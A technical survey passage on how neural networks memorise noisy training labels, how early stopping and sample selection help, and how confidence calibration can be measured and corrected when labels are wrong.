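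Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, argue that a large enough network, trained until it stops improving, reproduces the label noise in its predictions on new examples. It predicts class j for an example of true class i with probability Tᵢⱼ, the probability that the noise changes label i to label j. They trained a 110-layer network on half of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other half. At 70 percent symmetric noise, the frequencies of its predictions for each true class closely matched T.

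Their formula gives the score of such a network on held-out examples whose labels are equally noisy. The prediction and the recorded label agree if both are correct, which has probability (1 − ε)², or if both name the same wrong class. There are K − 1 wrong classes, and each contributes (ε/(K − 1))². The expected score is therefore

(1 − ε)² + ε²/(K − 1)

This assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent. For ten classes, the two imaginary networks compare as follows:

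| Noise ratio | Most likely label: true accuracy | Most likely label: score on noisy labels | Reproduced noise: true accuracy | Reproduced noise: score on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

At 80 percent noise, a difference of 80 points in true accuracy appears as a difference of 9 points on noisy labels, and a perfect classifier scores only 20 percent. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the general relation for symmetric noise, which in this report's notation is

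score on noisy labels = κ × true accuracy + ε/(K − 1)

The relative signal strength κ is 1/9 here. The ranking of two classifiers stays the same, but chance can easily hide it. With 5,000 held-out labels, a score of about 20 percent has a standard error of 0.6 points, which corresponds to 5 points of true accuracy.

Whether a real network ends up near one extreme or the other depends largely on when training stops. On MNIST with symmetric noise, Toner and Storkey's network reached 88 percent accuracy when they stopped training early and 34 percent when they trained it for the full schedule.

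### The shared pattern comes first

The usual explanation is that a network first learns patterns shared by many examples, then fits the individual labels that contradict them.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both phases in a network that learned to tell aeroplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 20 percent of the labels flipped. At first, the network predicted the true class for more and more of the mislabelled images. Later, it gradually fitted all of the wrong labels.

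In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a simple network on MNIST with evenly spread wrong labels to study when memorisation sets in. They examined its predictions after each pass through the training data. One of their measures is highest when predictions are between undecided and certain. It peaked before memorisation began with up to 40 percent noise, but during memorisation at 60 percent and above.

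The study also tested whether the network was memorising individual errors. Its predictions for the training digits increasingly depended on which wrong label each digit had been given. There was almost no such dependence for test digits with newly drawn wrong labels, as expected if the network had no general rule for predicting the errors. The study covers one type of network and small, easy datasets.

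#### Why the order arises

Han and colleagues also derive the two phases mathematically for a small network and two classes. Each input in their model combines a signal shared by all members of its class with random detail unique to that input. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss.

Suppose there are 100 examples and 20 have wrong labels.

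1. At the start, the network is equally unsure about every example, so each has about the same influence on the weights. The 80 correct labels strengthen the response to the signal and the 20 wrong ones weaken it, which leaves a net influence of 60. Only one example acts on each random detail.
2. The network learns the signal and classifies all 100 examples by their true class. The correctly labelled ones now have small losses and little further influence.
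3. The 20 mislabelled examples have large losses, so they dominate the adjustments. Their effect on the signal meets resistance from the 80 correct labels, but nothing opposes their effect on their own random details. The network uses those details to fit the wrong labels.

Han and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there is a moment at the end of the first phase of training when every correctly labelled example has a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) and every mislabelled example has a loss above it. Stopping training at that moment gives a low test error. If training continues, the network fits a fixed share of the wrong labels, and the test error stays above half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates.

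An earlier proof, in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019), covers networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. The 2025 theory also describes how a network learns new features, which is closer to practice. However, it requires flip rates below 50 percent and errors that are random within each class, and its main experiments use only 10 and 20 percent noise.

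The same reasoning suggests why heavy noise does so much damage before the breakdown point. Among 100 examples of one class in a ten-class problem, the correct label outnumbers each other label by 100 when the labels are clean, but only by about 11 at 80 percent symmetric noise. This makes the training signal for the shared pattern about nine times weaker, while each example's random details affect training as strongly as before. The network can therefore start memorising examples before it has learned the pattern well.

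Wrong labels are harmful partly because they stay the same throughout training. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses a method that flips a new, randomly chosen small share of the labels at every step. This keeps memorisation within a fixed range while the response to the signal continues to grow.

#### Memorisation without much harm

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) prove in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* that a linear classifier for two classes can fit every wrong label and still come close to the best possible accuracy. This requires less than 50 percent noise and inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples. With so many dimensions, the random details of different inputs have almost nothing in common, so what the classifier memorises about one input hardly affects its prediction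 for another.

Han and colleagues' proof of lasting harm assumes the opposite, that the random details of training inputs recur in test inputs. A photograph's background is a plausible example. How much memorisation affects predictions on test inputs therefore depends on the data. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang observed that overfitting by a ResNet was harmless on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Chen and colleagues' experiments show that overfitting is harmful on CIFAR-10 too when the labels are heavily corrupted.

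#### An exception to the usual order

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used the whole training set for every weight update, rather than the usual small batches. Their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones from the start, both on MNIST and on their main task, adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. They suggest that, with full-batch training, each wrong label can influence the weights more than each correct one.

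The networks had nevertheless learned the rule for addition. In networks trained on correct labels, the weights of each artificial neuron form a wave pattern, and known mathematics explains how such waves can perform the addition. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. This raised test accuracy to nearly 100 percent, even for networks trained with 80 percent noise, so the rule was still there, hidden by memorisation. This method relied on knowing what a correct solution looks like. A more general method, which sorted whole neurons into useful and memorising ones, recovered less.

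### How much correct data it takes

A well-known early experiment gave a far more optimistic picture of heavy noise. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a set of correctly labelled examples and added α randomly labelled examples for each one. They drew the random labels from all classes, so some were correct by chance. The highest noise levels they tested on each dataset were:

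| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Share of labels that are wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 100 | 89.1% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 10 | 81.8% | 85% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 5 | 83.3% | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

(The shares of wrong labels follow from α and the number of classes.)

The CIFAR-10 result probably differs from the 37 percent that Yuan and colleagues found at a similar noise ratio mainly because Rolnick and colleagues had more correct data. Corrupting 80 percent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels leaves 10,000 correct ones. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct labels and added random ones, some of which were also correct by chance. They usually reused the same images, so a photograph could appear once with its correct label and ten times with random ones. On MNIST, using new images instead gave nearly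 the same accuracy. Rolnick and colleagues also chose the learning rate that performed best at each noise level, which is difficult without clean labels.

The number of clean labels needed rose steadily with the noise. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels for each one, and about 10,000 with 50 random labels for each. Including the random labels, the training sets had about 22,000 and 510,000 examples, a 23-fold increase. In theory, the data needed grows in proportion to 1/κ². For this kind of noise κ is 1/(1 + α), where α is the number of random labels per clean label, so the rule predicts a similar 21-fold increase.

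Larger batches also made networks more robust, probably because the effects of random labels partly cancel out within a batch. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect, accuracy no longer fell as noise increased. That simulation has no individual wrong labels to memorise, whereas Liu and Lu's full-batch training repeats the same errors at every step, which may be why it gave no such protection.

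The best learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the network's weights, fell as label noise rose. With more noise in each batch, smaller updates keep the network from moving far in a wrong direction.

In another experiment, some wrong classes were more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy on MNIST was similar to that with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. This held whether the errors favoured similar or dissimilar classes.

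### Stopping without clean data

Early stopping ends training before the network memorises many of the wrong labels. The standard way to choose when to stop is to monitor accuracy on held-out examples, but people with noisy training data often have no correctly labelled examples to hold out.

Toner and Storkey stopped training when accuracy on held-out noisy examples had not improved for ten epochs. They compared this with stopping on clean held-out labels, across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. Using noisy labels gave a better result, or one within the margin of error, in 93 percent of the combinations. Stopping early beat training for the full schedule in only 75 percent of them.

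Choosing the classifier that scores best on noisy labels is guaranteed to select the most accurate one only when the noise is symmetric and below the breakdown point. This method failed for decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple questions, on data with 42 percent pair noise. The tree that scored best on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18 points below that of the best tree. A neural network trained on the same data reached its best noisy accuracy and its best true accuracy at almost the same time, but the theory doesn't explain why.

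The agreement ended abruptly at the breakdown point, which was 33 percent for one kind of asymmetric noise on MNIST and 90 percent for symmetric noise on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Beyond that point, a classifier scores better on noisy labels by giving wrong answers.

Yuan and colleagues need no held-out data at all. Their method, Label Wave, works as follows:

1. After each epoch, count the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
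2. Average this count over the last few epochs to smooth it.
3. Stop when the average reaches its first low point, and keep the network from that epoch.

The count falls while the network learns the shared pattern. It rises again when the network begins to fit wrong labels, because this also disturbs its predictions for correctly labelled examples. In one experiment, the network soon lost its stable, correct predictions for more than half of those examples.

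On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent symmetric noise, the network selected using Label Wave had 81.6 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 80.3 percent when 5 percent of the data was held out for validation, and fell to 77.4 percent when 30 percent was held out, because less data remained for training. According to Yuan and colleagues, the method doesn't work when noise is very low or safeguards against memorisation are strong, because the count may then have no clear turning point.

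Stopping training at the right epoch cannot make up for poor learning before that point. At 80 percent symmetric noise, Label Wave came within half a point of the best epoch's accuracy, but that accuracy was only the 37 percent reported above. With instance-dependent noise, accuracy at the best epoch fell from 84 percent at 20 percent noise to 65 percent at 50 percent, 47 percent at 60 percent and 21 percent at 80 percent. This steep decline is expected because many inputs are past their breakdown point when this kind of noise exceeds 50 percent.

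### Selecting examples with small losses

The first phase can also help separate correct labels from wrong ones. Examples that fit the shared pattern soon have small losses, so many methods treat these as correctly labelled and train mainly on them. Co-teaching trains two networks, and in each batch, each network selects the examples with the smallest losses for the other to train on, so that a network doesn't simply reinforce its own mistakes. The noise ratio determines how many examples each network selects.

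*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) points out that sample selection can start too early, before the network has learned the correct labels, or too late, after it has memorised wrong ones. Heavy noise leaves little time between the two. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, co-teaching reached 82 percent accuracy at 50 percent symmetric noise but only 16 percent at 80 percent.

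They improved on this by first splitting the data in half. A network trained on one half predicts the labels of the other, and the method keeps the examples where the prediction matches the recorded label. The halves then swap roles. If the network merely reproduces the noise, the share of correct labels among those it keeps is

(1 − ε)² / [(1 − ε)² + ε²/(K − 1)]

With ten classes, this selection raises the share of correct labels from 50 to 90 percent at 50 percent noise, but only from 20 to 36 percent at 80 percent noise, where it also keeps only a fifth of the correct labels. In practice it did better than the formula predicts, because Chen and colleagues used a smaller network and trained it briefly, which limited memorisation. Repeating the selection and then applying co-teaching gave 52 percent accuracy at 80 percent noise.

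### When wrong labels agree with one another

Early stopping and small-loss selection both rely on correct labels forming the shared pattern, but a network learns any pattern that is common enough, including a wrong one. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every MNIST label with a wrong one, test accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, far below the 10 percent expected from guessing, because the network had learned to avoid the true class.

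Consistent errors can cause the same problem even when they are rare overall. In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) labelled all the landed aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 as automobiles. Only 2.7 percent of the dataset's labels were wrong, yet the network learned these errors early in training. No stopping point could separate them from correct labels, because all the landed aeroplanes had the same wrong label.

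In such cases, longer training can be more useful than early stopping. Bai and colleagues created a dataset with 20 classes, each made up of five subclasses, and relabelled one subclass of each class as another class. For example, whales, which belong with the aquatic mammals, became fish. They compared this with other kinds of noise at the same 20 percent ratio. They also tested how much useful information the network's internal representation still held after 300 epochs, by retraining only the final layer with clean labels:

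| Labels | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy after retraining the final layer with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Symmetric noise | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| Pair noise | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| One subclass mislabelled | 68.5% | 81.7% |

Mislabelling a whole subclass damaged the network's predictions the most but its internal representation the least. In that representation, whales mislabelled as fish still formed their own group, separate from real fish and close to other aquatic mammals.

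Bai and colleagues' correction method, NoiseCluster, uses these groups instead of clean labels. It trains the network well past the usual stopping point, then groups examples that share a label by their positions in the representation. It treats the largest group as correctly labelled and gives each smaller group the label of the class nearest to it. If most of the examples labelled "fish" were whales, the method would treat the whales as correctly labelled.

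## Confidence calibration when labels are noisy

A network trained on noisy labels can classify most examples correctly and still attach misleading probabilities to its answers. This matters when people use the probabilities to decide which predictions to check, as when a hospital sends uncertain diagnoses to a doctor. Noisy prediction calibration (NPC) doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because it could correct every wrong topic in a publisher's archive and still give each correct topic a probability of only 60 percent.

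### Expected calibration error

To calculate the ECE, sort a classifier's predictions into groups by confidence, usually called bins. In each bin b, compare the average confidence C_b with the accuracy A_b, the share of predictions that are correct. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin, out of N in total:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |A_b − C_b|

Suppose the publisher's classifier sorts 1,000 articles:

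| Confidence | Articles | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 65% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 70–80% | 300 | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

The ECE is 14 percent. It ignores the direction of each gap, and here the classifier is under-confident in the first bin and over-confident in the other two. Average confidence minus accuracy is 81 − 71 = +10 points, so the classifier is over-confident overall.

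A low ECE can be misleading. Suppose a classifier labels half the articles in the 50–60 percent bin with 51 percent confidence and is always right, and labels the other half with 59 percent confidence and is right one time in ten. Its average confidence and accuracy in the bin are both 55 percent, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) constructs an extreme case with an ECE of 0.3 percent. A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. In *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026), a network that had learned almost nothing gave every sign nearly the same probability. Its confidence and accuracy were both close to zero, and its ECE was 0.01 percent.

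### Why noise can push confidence either way

Networks become underconfident when they learn the frequencies of noisy labels and overconfident when they memorise the labels. When every input has one certain true class and symmetric noise is below the breakdown point, a network that fits the frequencies always predicts the true class but gives it a probability of only 1 − ε. A network that memorises its training labels and reproduces the noise gives every prediction a probability near 1 but is right only 1 − ε of the time.

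| Noise ratio, 10 classes | Fits the frequencies: confidence | Fits the frequencies: accuracy | Memorises: confidence | Memorises: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The ECE equals the noise ratio in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Noisy test labels would make it more misleading. At 80 percent noise, the network that is always right would agree with 20 percent of the test labels. Its confidence is also exactly 20 percent, so it would look perfectly calibrated.

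Real networks fall between these extremes, and where they fall probably depends partly on how long they are trained. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) found in *ProSelfLC* that networks trained on severely noisy labels are much less confident than they are accurate before they start to fit the wrong labels. Early stopping ends training at this stage, so it can select an accurate network that is badly under-confident. Wang and colleagues correct a network's training labels with its own predictions, which they first sharpen because low-confidence predictions would produce low-confidence labels.

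The loss function matters too. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* compares the standard loss, cross-entropy, with two losses designed to resist wrong labels, averaging three training runs for each:

| Loss | ECE, no added noise | ECE, 10% noise | ECE, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 28% | 31% | 37% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 29% | 27% | 24% |

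At 20 percent noise, the network trained with generalised cross-entropy was the most accurate and the worst calibrated. But its accuracy was only 46 percent, so the comparison may not apply to classifiers that work well.

### Under-confidence in fine-tuned language models

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of the direction of miscalibration. It studies Laya, a classifier built on a language model with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability.

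A larger language model wrote all the data, 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples. Given an intended answer, it wrote messages to fit it. The same model then received only the message and the options, and the example stayed in the dataset only if the model chose the intended answer.

Khan and Misri then corrupted some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Symmetric noise replaced the correct option with a random wrong one. Confusable-pair noise always replaced it with the same wrong option, the one that models trained on clean labels ranked highest. They computed ECE with 15 bins.

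| Training labels | Accuracy | Change in accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (average of 4 runs) | 86.9% | | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% symmetric noise | 86.7% | −0.2 points | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% symmetric noise | 83.5% | −3.4 points | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% symmetric noise | 78.1% | −8.7 points | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20% confusable-pair noise | 79.4% | −7.4 points | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

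Label noise lowered confidence much faster than it lowered accuracy. At 40 percent symmetric noise, Laya's accuracy was 78 percent and its average confidence was about 54 percent. At 10 percent noise, the expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly better than with clean labels, although the model had gone from over-confident to under-confident.

These results resemble those of the network that fits the label frequencies. Laya trained for only four passes through the data, which probably left little time for memorisation, though Khan and Misri didn't measure how well it fitted the wrong labels. Longer training harmed calibration even without added noise. With 143 clean examples, increasing training from four passes to 54 raised the ECE from 6.7 to 20.6 percent.

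Laya's training procedure may have caused part of the under-confidence. It ends with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence by bringing the probabilities closer together, without changing which class ranks first. The procedure chooses temperatures that suit a held-back tenth of the training examples, and in the noisy runs some of those examples were mislabeled too. At 40 percent noise, even a perfect classifier would agree with only about 60 percent of those labels, so the procedure would lower its confidence although its predictions were correct. No run separates this effect from that of the noisy training labels.

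Each noisy result also comes from a single run. The four clean runs had ECEs between 6.6 and 7.3 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps at 20 and 40 percent symmetric noise, though the exact size of those gaps is less certain. With half the training data, the ECE at 20 percent symmetric noise was 7.4 percent instead of 13.1. At 10 percent noise, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4.

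The test labels are also imperfect, since a language model from another family disagreed with 3.5 percent of them. On questions with a choice of named options, it disagreed 33 times and chose the confusable partner in 16 of those cases (48 percent), compared with about 27 percent expected from random choice among the wrong options. This hints that language models' labelling errors are closer to confusable-pair noise than to symmetric noise, but 33 cases is a small sample. Confusable-pair noise was also more harmful. Khan and Misri roughly estimate that the full training set with 20 percent noise was as useful as about 1,100 clean examples if the noise was symmetric and about 450 if it was confusable-pair noise.

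Zhuang and colleagues also found under-confidence when they tested DyGen, which corrects a classifier's predictions using its training dynamics. On 20newsgroup, a collection of online posts in 20 topics, with 40 percent symmetric noise, DyGen had an ECE of 13.93 percent, compared with 27.12 percent for the baseline, which trains several copies of a network and penalises them for disagreeing. DyGen was also more accurate, at about 80 percent compared with 74 percent.

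The authors attribute the baseline's under-confidence to the copies, because copies with low confidence lower the confidence of the others. The noise may also have contributed, since a network that fitted the label frequencies would have been about 60 percent confident. The result therefore shows that DyGen improved on one under-confident method, but not how much of the improvement came from correcting labels. An ECE of almost 14 percent is also still large.

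### Checking calibration with noisy labels

All these experiments used test labels without added noise, but people with noisy training data often have no such labels. They can still measure confidence easily, because it depends only on the classifier's output, but they have to infer accuracy.

For symmetric noise, Toner and Storkey's relation between true accuracy and the score on noisy labels also holds within a bin. If A is the true accuracy and κ is the relative signal strength, 1 − εK/(K − 1), the expected accuracy on noisy labels is

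Ã = κA + ε/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives

A = (Ã − ε/(K − 1)) / κ

With ten classes and 80 percent noise, κ is 1/9, so an error of 1 point in Ã becomes an error of 9 points in A. The table shows the effect on a bin of 1,000 predictions with a true accuracy of 90 percent. The last two columns give the estimate of A when the assumed noise ratio is wrong by two points.

| Noise ratio, 10 classes | Accuracy on noisy labels | Effect of a 1-point error | Standard error of A | Estimate if ε is 2 points too low | Estimate if ε is 2 points too high |
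|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.2% | 1.3 points | 1.8 points | 87.8% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 45.6% | 2.3 points | 3.5 points | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| 80% | 18.9% | 9 points | 11.1 points | 76.7% | 110% |

A small error in the assumed noise rate ε has little effect when the true rate is 20 percent, but a large effect when it is 80 percent. At 80 percent, assuming 78 percent makes the classifier look 13 points less accurate than it is, and assuming 82 percent gives an estimated accuracy above 100 percent. Underestimating the noise makes a classifier seem over-confident, and overestimating it makes the classifier seem under-confident.

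Random error also inflates the ECE, because gaps in either direction add to it. With bins of 1,000 predictions and 80 percent noise, a perfectly calibrated classifier would typically appear to have an ECE of around 8 percent, even if ε were known exactly.

The formula assumes that, for a given true class, wrong labels are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. A network may have memorised its training labels, so the formula needs held-out examples. It also fails when people and classifiers make the same mistakes. If both tend to call articles about telescope cameras "technology", the formula counts many of those shared mistakes as correct predictions.

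#### Temperature scaling with a correction

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, builds this correction into temperature scaling:

1. Sort the held-out examples by confidence and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. Measure the accuracy on noisy labels in each bin, correct it with the formula, and limit the result to between 0 and 100 percent.
3. Choose the temperature that brings average confidence closest to the corrected accuracies.

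For asymmetric noise, the method counts how often each prediction occurs with each noisy label in a bin. Multiplying this table of counts by the inverse of the transition matrix T estimates the counts for the true labels, and the fraction of those counts on the diagonal estimates the bin's accuracy.

Penso first tested the method on medical images with networks trained on clean labels, so that only the labels used for temperature scaling were noisy. The noise was symmetric at a known ratio of 20 percent. The table gives the calibration error of one network, ResNet-50, using bins of equal size:

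| Dataset | No scaling | Ordinary scaling, noisy labels | Corrected scaling, noisy labels | Ordinary scaling, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6% | 11.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Skin lesions | 3.5% | 18.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Colon tissue | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

On all three datasets, ordinary temperature scaling with noisy labels left ResNet-50 worse calibrated than no scaling. The noisy labels made correct predictions look wrong, which made the networks seem over-confident, so scaling lowered their confidence too far. The corrected version did about as well as scaling with clean labels and still worked at up to 40 percent noise.

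In a harder test, the training labels were also noisy and the method had to estimate T from them. The results depended on the estimate. On the colon images with 20 percent noise, the corrected method had a calibration error of 2.6 percent, against 12.3 percent for ordinary scaling. On the full set of chest X-rays, where more than 60 percent of the images show no disease, its error at 5 percent noise was 12.8 percent, against 5.9 percent for ordinary scaling. With the true T, its error was only 4.3 percent. Penso attributes the failure to the uneven class sizes, for which there was no reliable way to estimate T.

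### Using several annotators

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, estimate the ECE of two-class predictors from the labels of several people. Here the ECE compares the predicted probability of the positive class with how often that class occurs. Let a be the probability that an annotator labels a truly negative example positive, and b the probability that the same annotator labels a truly positive example positive. The method replaces each label A, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, with

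(A − a)/(b − a)

Suppose a doctor gives a positive label to 20 percent of healthy patients and 70 percent of sick ones. A positive label then counts as (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6 and a negative one as −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. The average is 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 for sick patients and 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 for healthy ones. Although the individual values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, their averages equal the true labels, which is enough to estimate the ECE. A majority vote among doctors generally doesn't guarantee this, however many patients they label.

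Hanada and Futami prove a three-part bound on the estimate's error. One part comes from grouping predictions into bins, one from the limited number of examples, and one from mistakes about a and b. The last two grow in proportion to 1/(b − a). For symmetric noise with two classes, b − a is 1 − 2ε, so these parts are five times as large at 40 percent noise as with perfect annotators, and ten times as large at 45 percent.

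The annotators' error rates are usually unknown, and identifying them normally takes three independent labels per example. Hanada and Futami need only two because they split the examples into two groups, one with low predicted probabilities and one with high. In each group they measure how often the first annotator gives a positive label, how often the second does, and how often both do. This gives six measurements for six unknowns, namely two error rates for each annotator and the share of positives in each group.

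The two groups must differ in their share of positives, and each annotator must give positive labels more often to positive examples than to negative ones. The annotators must also make their mistakes independently, with the same error rates for easy and difficult examples. The last two conditions are the least likely to hold in practice, because a blurred X-ray can mislead two doctors at once. In tests with simulated annotators, the corrected ECE stayed close to the ECE calculated from true labels, while recalibrating on uncorrected labels could make the true calibration worse.

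### Recalibrating without knowing the noise ratio

*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a classifier without estimating the label noise. Its method, loss-weighted calibration (LWCal), starts from isotonic regression, which learns a rule for converting predicted probabilities into more accurate ones without reversing the order of any two predictions. LWCal gives less weight to held-out labels that contradict the classifier, instead of weighting all of them equally as ordinary isotonic regression does.

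The weight is 0.5 for an example with the median loss, falls towards a minimum of 0.05 for higher losses, and rises towards 1 for lower ones. A second version, Gated-LWCal, gradually returns to the classifier's original probabilities once the classifier disagrees with more than 29 percent of the labels, and uses only those probabilities at 41 percent.

LWCal therefore assumes that a label that contradicts the classifier's prediction is probably wrong. But correctly labelled examples that are hard to classify also have high loss. Giving these examples less influence hides the classifier's real mistakes and can make it over-confident.

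Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine small two-class datasets, using random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They corrupted the training and calibration labels and kept the test labels clean. These are the average ECEs over symmetric noise and a form of asymmetric noise that mostly hides positive cases:

| Noise ratio | No recalibration | Isotonic regression | LWCal | Gated-LWCal |
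|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 19.7% | 15.1% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| 40% | 18.5% | 16.6% | 19.8% | 20.0% |

LWCal and Gated-LWCal improve calibration substantially at 10 and 20 percent label noise, but at 40 percent both are worse than leaving the classifier unchanged. Averaged over all noise ratios, LWCal lowered the ECE from 19.1 to 8.0 percent under symmetric noise, but only from 18.5 to 14.6 percent under asymmetric noise. The safeguard in Gated-LWCal didn't prevent the failure at 40 percent, probably because the classifier had learned some of the label errors and so disagreed with fewer noisy labels than it should have.

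### Evidence at 50 percent noise and above

Very little of this evidence covers cases where half or more of the labels are wrong. The experiments on Laya, corrected temperature scaling and LWCal stop at 40 percent. Zhuang and colleagues tested DyGen at 50 percent and above, but at those levels they reported its classification performance, not its ECE.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) presents an automated research system and includes a paper that the system wrote about label noise and calibration. According to that paper, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 85 percent with clean labels to about 60 percent at 50 percent noise, while the expected calibration error (ECE) reached 35 percent under asymmetric noise and rose more slowly under symmetric noise. On MNIST, the ECE also rose under asymmetric noise, even though accuracy stayed above 90 percent.

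A comment printed alongside the paper corrects the 85 percent figure to 75 percent. The ECE alone doesn't show whether the networks were over- or under-confident. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which reprints the same study, reports that they trained for 100 epochs. That is long enough to make memorisation and over-confidence plausible. If the asymmetric noise followed the usual CIFAR-10 recipe, which affects only five of the ten classes, a stated rate of 50 percent means that 25 percent of all labels were wrong.

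In the two-class experiments, LWCal failed at 40 percent symmetric noise. That leaves a relative signal strength of 0.2, the same as 72 percent noise with ten classes, so similar methods may also fail at around 70 percent noise with ten classes, though none of these studies tested this.

At very high noise ratios, a small set of correct labels would help more than a large set of noisy ones. For a bin in which 90 percent of predictions are right, 900 correct labels are enough to estimate the accuracy with a standard error of 1 percentage point. With ten classes and 80 percent symmetric noise, the same precision requires about 124,000 noisy labels and exact knowledge of the noise ratio.

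## Correcting a trained classifier's predictions with a generative model

Noisy prediction calibration (NPC), the method of Bae and colleagues, trains a second model to correct a trained classifier's predictions. Unlike temperature scaling, which changes only the classifier's confidence, NPC can change the predicted class. It requires the training inputs and the classifier's predictions for them, but not the true labels or the noise ratio. Because NPC leaves the classifier itself unchanged, it also works for classifiers that are impractical to retrain.

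### The correction matrix

NPC starts from a rule of probability that holds for any classifier:

P(y = j | x) = Σₖ P(y = j | ŷ = k, x) × P(ŷ = k | x)

The last factor is the probability that the classifier assigns to class k. The factor before it is the probability that the true class is j given that the prediction is k. For K classes, these conditional probabilities form a K × K matrix, H(x), with entries Hₖⱼ(x) and rows that sum to 1.

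H and the transition matrix T run in opposite directions. T starts from the true class and gives the probability of each noisy label, and most methods that use T build it into the training loss, which changes the classifier. H starts from a finished classifier's prediction and gives the probability of each true class. Bae and colleagues prove that the two are related:

Hₖⱼ(x) = [P(y = j | x) / P(ŷ = k | x)] × Σᵢ P(ŷ = k | ỹ = i, x) × Tⱼᵢ(x)

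(The paper prints the indices of T in the other order, but its proof gives this one.) The formula is Bayes' rule again. The sum over noisy labels i is the probability that an example of true class j gets prediction k. If the classifier has memorised all its labels, ŷ equals ỹ, so the sum reduces to Tⱼₖ and H is the posterior for a noisy label. For the telescope article under 50 percent symmetric noise, the "technology" row of H would give 38 percent to science and 56 percent to technology, as before.

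The proof assumes that once the input x and its noisy label are known, the prediction ŷ gives no further information about the true label. Bae and colleagues consider this natural because the classifier was trained only on noisy labels, but it holds for any fixed classifier that computes ŷ from x alone. The prediction is still useful because it condenses what the classifier learned from thousands of other examples.

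### A prior from the neighbours

Nobody observes the true labels, so NPC can't count how often prediction k occurs with true class j. It instead uses a generative model, which describes how the data could have arisen. For each input, the model draws a list of class probabilities to represent the true label y, and then draws a label that depends on the input and this list. During training, the classifier's prediction ŷ takes the place of that label.

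The list comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The distribution has one positive parameter per class, and a class's average probability is its parameter divided by the sum of the parameters. With parameters (1, 1, 1), every list is equally likely. With (1, 3, 1), the second class has an average probability of 60 percent and the others 20 percent each.

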